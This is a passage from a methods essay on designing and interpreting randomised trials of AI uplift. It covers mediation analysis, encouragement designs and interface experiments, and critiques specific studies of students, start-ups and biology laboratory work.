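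In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues collected some of the data needed for such an analysis. They recorded participants' attitudes to language models, confidence in their abilities and perfectionism in both arms, and all of these might predict heavy use. But they surveyed participants in the fifth session, when access to the AI model may already have influenced the answers. Any estimate would also be very imprecise, because the AI arm had only about 38 heavy users.

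In *Principal Stratification*, Pearl (2011) asks whether the method is a goal or only a tool. For an uplift trial, the answer depends on the question being studied. Someone deciding who should get access to the model would want to know how much access helps people who would use it heavily, but could not use that figure to decide whether to encourage heavier use.

### Splitting uplift into direct and indirect parts

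Mediation analysis estimates how much of the uplift arises because access changed a particular behaviour. The behaviour needs to exist in both arms. Message counts are a poor choice because a model can hardly help someone who never uses it, so we already know that nearly all the uplift must come through some kind of use. The date of a participant's first attempt would be more informative, since controls make first attempts too.

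In the simplest version, the researcher fits two equations:

days gained = i₁ + a × AI + error₁

success = i₂ + c′ × AI + b × days gained + error₂

"Days gained" counts how much earlier than some fixed date the participant made a first attempt. Here *a* is the effect of access on the starting date, and *b* is the difference in success that goes with starting one day earlier among people in the same arm. The total effect of access then splits in two:

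total effect = c′ + a × b

The product a × b is the indirect effect of access, through starting earlier, and c′ is the direct effect, through everything else. Suppose access raises the success rate by 14 percentage points and leads people to start four days earlier, and each day earlier is associated with a success rate two points higher. The indirect effect is then 4 × 2 = 8 points, and the direct effect is the remaining 6.

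This simple arithmetic depends on an outcome that nobody can observe in any trial. Write Y(1, M(0)) for the result a person would get with the model if they still started on the day they would have started without it. The indirect effect is the average difference between Y(1, M(1)) and Y(1, M(0)), and the direct effect is the average difference between Y(1, M(0)) and Y(0, M(0)). Rubin writes that intermediate outcomes can confuse even great statisticians, and names R. A. Fisher, who pioneered randomised experiments, as an example.

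To estimate the two parts, the researcher has to assume that nothing unmeasured affects both the behaviour and the outcome. Random assignment prevents this confounding in the total effect and in *a*, the effect of access on behaviour, but not in *b*, the effect of behaviour on the outcome. For example, organised people may start early and also keep better notes, in which case the estimate of *b* would include some of the benefit of the notes. The researcher also has to assume that access doesn't change another factor that affects both behaviour and outcome. A model might make people more confident, and confidence might lead them both to start earlier and to persist after failures. Measuring confidence wouldn't solve this problem, because it is another post-treatment variable.

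In a sensitivity analysis, the researcher supposes that the true benefit of starting a day earlier differs from the observed two points, then recalculates the answer to see how much it depends on the assumption.

| True benefit of starting a day earlier | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 12 points | 2 points |
| 2 points (as observed) | 8 points | 6 points |
| 1 point | 4 points | 10 points |
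| None | 0 points | 14 points |

The total stays at 14 points because it comes from the random assignment. But the split between the two parts could be almost anything unless the researcher has good reason to think hidden causes are weak.

### Two experiments with students

Two studies each combine a randomised trial with an analysis of how students chose to use AI. In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026) taught 318 university students Python or game theory in a single session of about two hours. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) followed 153 students through part of a course on mathematical proofs at Carnegie Mellon University.

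| | Yi and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised | Access to GPT while studying | Access to two AI tools after the first or the second midterm |
| Only observed | University rank, prior knowledge, how students used GPT | Confidence, choice of tool, number of messages |
| Can support | Effect of access on exam scores, and whether it differs by background | Effect of earlier access on homework and on the next exam |
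| Cannot support | That a certain way of using GPT raises scores | That sending more messages lowers scores |

### Background and behaviour among 318 students

In the trial by Yi and colleagues, 212 students could use GPT while studying and 106 could not. Everyone then took an exam without GPT. The researchers read the chat records from the assignment before the exam and sorted the students in the AI arm into five patterns of use. They called two of these "limited engagement": not using GPT at all, and copying its answers. The other three were "proactive and critical": trying a problem before asking, checking GPT's answers, and correcting its mistakes.

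The researchers compared the exam scores of students with each usage pattern with those of the control arm and found that proactive students did better than controls. This is the same mistake as comparing heavy users with all controls. The control arm also had careless students, who would have copied from GPT if they could, and they lowered its average. Even if GPT taught nobody anything, the diligent students in one arm would probably score higher on average than the other arm as a whole.

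The title's claim comes from a mediation-style calculation within the AI arm. In game theory, each step up in university rank (from outside the Chinese top 500, to the top 500, to the top 50) went with 1.765 more exam points. After adjusting for whether students were proactive, the figure fell to 1.524. The share that behaviour "accounts for" is

(1.765 − 1.524) / 1.765 = 13.7%

Each step up in rank went with a 17-percentage-point higher chance of being proactive, and proactive students scored about 1.4 points more than others of the same rank. Multiplying these two figures gives the drop of 0.24 points (0.17 × 1.4 ≈ 0.24). For prior knowledge, behaviour accounts for 18.9%. In Python, the shares are 30.5% for university rank and 31.7% for prior knowledge.

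So at least two-thirds of each background advantage remains after accounting for behaviour. The abstract says that this adjustment "substantially weakens or eliminates" the links, but "eliminates" can refer only to Python, where the remaining links are no longer statistically significant. That part of the AI arm had 54 students, so a link can still be large after it loses significance.

The control arm raises a more serious doubt. Yi and colleagues report how much steeper the relationship between background and exam scores was with GPT than without it. Subtracting that difference from the AI arm's slope gives the slope for students without GPT.

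| Exam points per step up in background | AI arm | AI arm, adjusted for behaviour | Control arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game theory, university rank | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Game theory, prior knowledge | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Python, university rank | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Python, prior knowledge | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

In game theory, background mattered almost as much without GPT as with it, so the way students used GPT can't have created the better-prepared students' advantage. More likely, the students who tried problems before asking GPT would have learned more with or without it. In Python, background seemed to matter more with GPT, but none of the four differences between the arms is statistically significant, and the researchers call this part of the work exploratory. The abstract's statement that better-prepared students tended to benefit more therefore has little support.

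A standard mediation analysis at least starts from a randomised cause. This one starts from students' backgrounds, which nobody assigned, so randomisation protects neither the link from background to behaviour nor the link from behaviour to outcome. Yi and colleagues acknowledge in their methods section that the calculation describes associations, not causes. But they also call behaviour a "key pathway" and advise teaching students to try problems before consulting AI, which may be good advice but was not tested in this study.

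### Messages and exam scores in a proof course

Chen and colleagues gave students a chatbot and a tool that commented on their written proofs. Students had to submit an attempt to get comments, but they could ask the chatbot anything. The researchers randomly chose 75 students to receive both tools after the first midterm, and the other 78 received them after the second.

While only the first group had access, its homework scores were 2.56 points higher (95% interval 0.17 to 4.94). On the second midterm, which everyone took without AI, it scored an estimated 2.47 points lower (interval 5.60 lower to 0.66 higher). The researchers report no significant difference on the midterm. The result is also fairly good evidence against a meaningful gain on that exam, since the upper end of the interval is a gain of less than one point. Both comparisons include the 16 students in the first group who never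 used either tool, so they still compare the groups as randomly assigned.

After the second midterm, everyone had access to the chatbot, so there was no longer a control arm. Every 100 messages a student sent it between then and the third midterm were associated with a score 3.02 points lower on that exam (95% interval 0.36 to 5.67), after adjusting for earlier confidence, second midterm score and use of the homework tool. Chen and colleagues think students may have let the chatbot do the reasoning they needed to practise.

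In the same study, less confident students also used the chatbot more. Among students with the same second-midterm score, each extra point of confidence on a seven-point scale was associated with 39% fewer messages. Confounding by need would produce this pattern. Adjusting for confidence removes some of the distortion, but students reported their confidence after the first midterm. A student who began to struggle two months later would send many messages and do badly on the exam, and neither the confidence rating nor the second-midterm score would fully account for this.

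In the mediation analysis, each additional point of confidence was associated with 20.6 fewer chatbot messages, and each message with an exam score 0.0302 points lower. The indirect association through messages is therefore −20.6 × −0.0302, or 0.62 exam points (interval 0.12 to 1.56). Across all paths in the analysis, a point of confidence was associated with a score about 6.6 points higher, so the path through messages makes up about 9% of the total. As with the 318 students, nobody randomised confidence or the number of messages, and the calculation does not use assignment to early or late access.

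Chen and colleagues found that the link between messages and exam scores remained after they included the original access group in the statistical model and reduced the influence of very high message counts. Neither check can detect an unmeasured cause, but a sensitivity analysis can show how strong one would have to be to explain the link. The published p-value and sample size imply a correlation of about −0.20 between messages and exam scores after the adjustments. An unmeasured cause could explain all of it if, after the same adjustments, it had a correlation of 0.45 with messages and −0.45 with scores, because the product of the two is about −0.20.

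Much weaker correlations, of about 0.21 and −0.21, would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant. Confidence, which the researchers measured, has links of roughly that size or larger (−0.25 with messages and 0.31 with exam scores, on a comparable scale). Falling behind during the term could easily matter as much.

The paper recommends against using an open-ended chatbot as a tutor, partly because use of the homework tool was not linked to lower exam scores. But students also chose how much to use the homework tool, and the researchers acknowledge that their estimates do not show that the two tools had different effects. Every student received both tools at the same time, so the random assignment can't show whether the chatbot was worse than the homework tool.

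## Experiments that change how participants use the model

Researchers can test whether participants do better when they try a problem before asking the model. They give everyone in the trial the model and tell a randomly chosen half to make their own attempt first. Because the assignment is random, confounding by need can't explain a difference in results between the two halves. Researchers also get chat logs from both halves, which they wouldn't get from a control group without the model.

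Participants do not always follow instructions, and researchers cannot force a novice to ask good questions for eight weeks. In an encouragement design, researchers randomise only who is encouraged to adopt a behaviour, for example with a reminder, and record how many people respond. They can then estimate the effect of the behaviour.

### From the effect of a push to the effect of a behaviour

The estimate is a ratio:

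effect of the behaviour = effect of the push on the outcome / effect of the push on the behaviour

Suppose 200 novices grow cells with a model's help, and a random half get a reminder each session to send the model a photo of their dish.

| | Reminder | No reminder | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send photographs | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Succeed | 62% | 54% | 8 points |

The estimated effect of sending photographs is 8/0.40, or 20 percentage points. Of the participants, 30% would send photographs without the reminder, 30% wouldn't send them even with it, and 40% send them only if reminded. If the reminder helps only by getting people to send photographs, it makes no difference to the first two groups. The whole 8-point gain then comes from the remaining 40%, whose success rate must have risen by 20 points. Economists call these people compliers and the 20 points a local average treatment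 effect. This estimate doesn't show how much photographs would help the people who never send them.

The ratio is valid only if the push changes behaviour, doesn't lead anyone to do the opposite (for example, by annoying them), and affects the outcome only through the behaviour. The last condition is the hardest to defend because the trial's data can't confirm it. Suppose the reminder also makes everyone look at their cells more carefully, which by itself raises success by three points. Photographs then account for only five of the eight points, and their true effect is 12.5 points, not 20. If the reminder had persuaded only 10% of people, the same three-point side effect would have inflated the estimate by 30 points.

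Researchers can look for side effects by giving the reminder to some participants who have no model. If those participants also do better, the reminder must do more than change how participants use the model.

A yes-or-no measure of use can cause a similar error. The reminder might lead people who already sent one photograph to send ten, and the formula would count their improvement as part of the effect on people who had just started sending photographs.

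Dividing by the response also magnifies chance error. In the example, the 8-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so the 20-point estimate has a standard error of about 17. The weaker the response, the more participants a trial needs. With a response of 0.4, it needs 1/0.4², or 6.25, times as many to match the precision of a trial in which everyone did as they were told.

### GPT-4 in a course with 5,831 students

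Nie, Chandak and colleagues ran a large trial of this kind in 2023 in Code in Place, a free online programming course (*The GPT Surprise*, 2024). The push was an offer of GPT-4. A randomly chosen 3,581 students got an email about it and a button on the course home page that opened a chat, while the other 2,250 got neither. Nine days later, everyone could take an optional exam.

| | Offered GPT-4 | Not offered GPT-4 |
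|---|---|---|
| Used it before the exam | 14.2% | 0% |
| Took the exam | 44.1% | 48.4% |
| Average score of those who took it | 87.0 | 86.1 |

More than half of the students had no exam score, so Nie and colleagues estimated the effects in two ways. They first left these students out, then used a statistical model to predict their scores from their backgrounds and earlier activity. The table gives the effects in exam points, with 90% intervals.

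| Missing scores | Effect of the offer on all students | Effect of use on those who took it up |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.91 (0.00 to 1.89) | 4.49 (−0.31 to 9.66) |
| Predicted | 0.67 (−0.37 to 1.72) | 6.86 (0.30 to 14.13) |

The first row follows the formula. About 20% of the exam-takers who had been offered GPT-4 used it, and 0.91/0.20 is about 4.5. In the second row, 0.67/0.142 is about 4.7, but the paper emphasises a figure of 6.86, and Nie and colleagues do not explain the difference. They acknowledge that the 6.86 is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests they ran. Even without that correction, a conventional 95% interval would probably include zero.

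A bigger problem is that the offer reduced participation in the exam by 4.3 percentage points (95% interval 1.7 to 6.9). If the offer affected participation only through the use of GPT-4, the entire fall would have to come from the 14.2% of students who used it, and their participation would have dropped by 4.3/0.142, or about 30 points. Since 62.4% of them took the exam, about 93% would have taken it if they had not used GPT-4, compared with 41% of the students who ignored the offer. Even at the lower end of the interval, the figure would be 74%. The announcement more likely discouraged some students who never opened the chat from taking the exam.

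Only students who took the exam have scores, and the offer changed who took it. This could distort the comparison even if the offer affected scores only through use, as Nie and colleagues assume. If the offer drew no additional students to the exam, it kept away about 9% of those who would otherwise have taken it (4.3 of 48.4). If these missing students would have scored ten points lower than the rest, which is only about half a standard deviation, their absence alone would raise the average by 0.9 points, the whole difference between the groups. Predicting the missing scores solves this problem only if students' recorded traits capture every reason that weaker students stayed away.

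Nie and colleagues point out that students who ignored GPT-4 scored about the same as the control group, which suggests that the announcement alone had little effect on scores. However, the control group includes students who would have used GPT-4 if offered it. If the estimate of 4.5 points is right, these would-be users scored about 84, while students who ignored the offer scored 86.6. That is possible but surprising, because the students who used GPT-4 had attended more classes beforehand and done slightly better on the coding exercise in their applications.

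The trial is therefore good evidence that announcing GPT-4 reduced participation in this course, but weak evidence that using it raised scores. A third group that read about GPT-4 without getting access would have helped separate the effect of the announcement from the effect of use. Students could use the public version of ChatGPT, though only about 2% said in a survey that they had.

In the same trial, Nie and colleagues randomly assigned students with access to see suggested questions about coding, learning resources or emotional support, or no suggestions. The suggestions changed what students asked. In the coding group, 53.3% of conversations were about clarifying a concept, compared with 37.6% in the resources group. The researchers found no difference in educational outcomes between the groups.

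The kind of question could still affect scores. Each group had only about 80 users who took the exam, so the difference between two groups' averages has a standard error of about 2.7 points. Even if making every conversation about concepts raised scores by ten points, a 15.7-percentage-point increase in the share of such conversations would raise the average by only 1.6 points.

### Changing the interface

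When software can impose a behaviour, researchers don't need to encourage it. An early example is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked about 200 people to choose ingredient swaps that would lower the carbohydrates in meals. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of them wrong. Some participants saw each suggestion with an explanation straight away. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait for the suggestion, or click to see it.

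The designs that interrupted people in these ways reduced over-reliance compared with showing explanations straight away. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so an interface that works in a trial may be less helpful to the people who most need it.

Requiring participants to decide before they see the model's answer also makes them spend longer on the question. Comparing this design with one that only makes them wait can help separate the effect of deciding from the effect of the extra time. Planting errors in the model's answers would show whether participants had become better at spotting wrong answers or just less willing to follow any answer.

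### Teaching 515 start-ups where to use AI

Instruction usually changes even more things at once. In *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning describe a trial with 515 start-ups in a business training programme. Every firm received AI models, credits to use them, and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, a summary from Koning's own institute, the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. A randomly chosen group also studied how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, while the control group attended workshops on general business practice.

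The firms that studied these cases found 44% more uses for AI than the other group, an average of 8.8 per firm compared with 6.1 (Nielsen, *Redesigning Workflows for AI*). The firms that studied the cases also completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Because both groups had the same tools and technical training, the trial is good evidence that what people learn about using AI can matter when access is equal.

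The trial doesn't show which lesson mattered. Its registration, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), describes workshops that encouraged founders to apply AI across the firm, build it into their product and rethink how the business produced things. The workshops' examples also contained ordinary business advice. According to Nielsen, one showed a founder who had AI tools build the same idea in three ways, then tested the best version with users and improved it during the session. Another showed a company that sold a manual service first and put off raising money. Founders could have copied the user testing or the delay in fundraising without finding another use for AI.

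The second example also complicates one of the study's main findings, a 39.5% fall in demand for outside investment. The researchers take the fall as evidence that AI let firms grow with less capital, but it may partly reflect founders following the example, which showed how to delay fundraising.

In *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, Buteau also reports an estimate that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26%. This estimate comes from applying the encouragement formula to the workshops. Firms in the workshop group found 2.7 more uses, and 1.26^2.7 is about 1.9, so the calculation attributes the entire difference in revenue to the number of uses. Any benefit from testing prototypes or delaying fundraising would make the 26% too high. The count of uses may also be unreliable, because founders reported the uses themselves and the workshops taught one group what to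 look for.

The revenue result calls for some caution, even as an estimate of the whole package's effect. Kim, Kim and Koning registered revenue as a secondary outcome, and the gains were largest among firms at the 90th percentile and above. An average that depends heavily on a few very successful firms can change a lot by chance.

Researchers can isolate the effect of one behaviour by varying the parts of a package separately in a factorial design. Suppose they randomly assign participants to four groups: one receives no instruction, one is told to try each problem before asking the model, one is told to ask the model to criticise its own answers, and one is told to do both. If success rates are 50%, 58%, 54% and 62%, the instruction to try first adds eight percentage points and the instruction to ask for criticism adds four. Every participant contributes to both estimates, so testing two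 habits takes no more people than testing one. Finding out whether the two habits together add more than the sum of their separate effects would take many more people, as with any interaction.

### What to record and decide in advance

In an encouragement trial, researchers need to log each step between the encouragement and the behaviour. Nie and colleagues recorded that 77.6% of the students they emailed opened the email and 15.1% clicked the link. Most students therefore opened the email but did not click the link, so sending it again might have done little. Logs should also separate messages by task.

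Researchers have to choose the main measure of use before anyone sees the results. For the photograph reminder, they could count people who ever sent a photograph, photographs per session, or photographs that led someone to change what they did. If they choose afterwards, they can easily find a measure that fits the results. The start-up study's registration listed the number of AI uses as a primary outcome and marked the analysis of founders' written answers as exploratory.

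Planning subgroups in advance protects against the same problem. In the coding course, the offer seemed to raise exam participation from 27.5% to 42.3% among the 180 students from the least developed countries. If the offer made no difference, a gap this large would occur about 4.5% of the time. But Nie and colleagues ran 15 tests, and correcting for them raises that figure to 68%. The result justifies another trial, but it isn't evidence that the offer helped these students.

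Before they assigned the workshops, Kim, Kim and Koning recorded how much AI each firm already used and balanced the two groups on it. A laboratory trial could similarly give everyone the model for a week, record how they use it, and then randomise who gets a reminder or which interface they get. Heavy use in that first week would be a baseline trait, so researchers could fairly compare the reminder's effect on heavy and light users.

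People who label the chats should not know who received the push or who succeeded. A student who copies a suggested question reveals which suggestions they saw, and therefore which group they were in. Researchers can remove the copied text before labelling, or ask the labellers to guess each student's group and check whether their guesses are better than chance.

### Three sets of recommendations

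Researchers planning a biology trial can draw on three documents, which were written for different purposes.

| | *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* | *STREAM (ChemBio)* | Romero-Severson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Randomised trials of people using AI | Reports of chemical and biological tests, mainly of standalone models | Future laboratory uplift studies |
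| Use of the model | Check that participants follow the rules on AI use, and keep the model version fixed | Report the exact version, active safeguards and elicitation methods | Observe participants directly, and record their prompts and their mistakes in each segment |
| Statistical evidence | p < 0.005 for new causal claims, with effect sizes and intervals | Uncertainty and the number of test runs | Detailed description instead of one significance test |
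| Before the results | Specify the analysis, and report any departures from the plan | State what would disprove the conclusions, and whether this was registered in advance | Define the threat, then choose outcomes that fit it |

The 0.005 threshold would reduce false positives, but a trial would need about 70% more participants to keep the same 80% chance of detecting an effect. To detect an average uplift of 13.6 points in cell culture, it would need about 660 people instead of 390. Few biology trials could recruit that many people, and a test of whether a reminder changes success would need even more.

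Chat logs from a biology trial may contain hazardous information. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends leaving such details out of the public report and giving them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, which then provides a statement for the report. This would let someone outside the research team check a claim about how participants used the model without making the participants' questions public.

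Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for uplift studies, because participants vary so much in aptitude and motivation and the outcome is so hard to measure. They want observation to count as much as the numbers. They recommend that several observers independently record what participants do, without guessing what participants think or feel, and note the number and type of mistakes in each segment of the task.

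In the researchers' preparatory work, volunteers first used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. They repeatedly got instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none, and they found the voice and interruptions distracting. After watching the volunteers, the researchers switched to a text-based model, which seemed to solve the problem.

Variation between people is a reason to randomise more of them rather than give up on testing. An observer who sees a model's instructions confuse a participant can't tell whether a web page would have confused the same person. The proposed rule for choosing a sample size is also doubtful. It sets the number of participants given the model at one divided by the chance that an attacker would give up after a failure, so a 1% chance would mean 100 participants. The researchers justify this as a way to catch uplift that occurs 1% of the time,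 but the chance of giving up is not the chance of uplift. Even with 100 participants, there would be a 37% chance (0.99^100) of seeing no case of such uplift.

Researchers who use observation also still need to define success beforehand. The results of the small Los Alamos study, for example, depend on which of its outcomes one uses.

| Definition of success | With the model | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
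| Passed every stage on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Passed every stage within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Final laboratory test confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The gap is two people under the first definition and one under each of the others. The methods section defines success by the final test, but the paper's summary of completion rates uses the first two definitions.

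For the longer term, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that several institutions jointly run one or more large experiments to find exactly where a model helps or misleads people. Researchers could then turn those situations into tests for new models, since models change too quickly to repeat a laboratory trial with each one.
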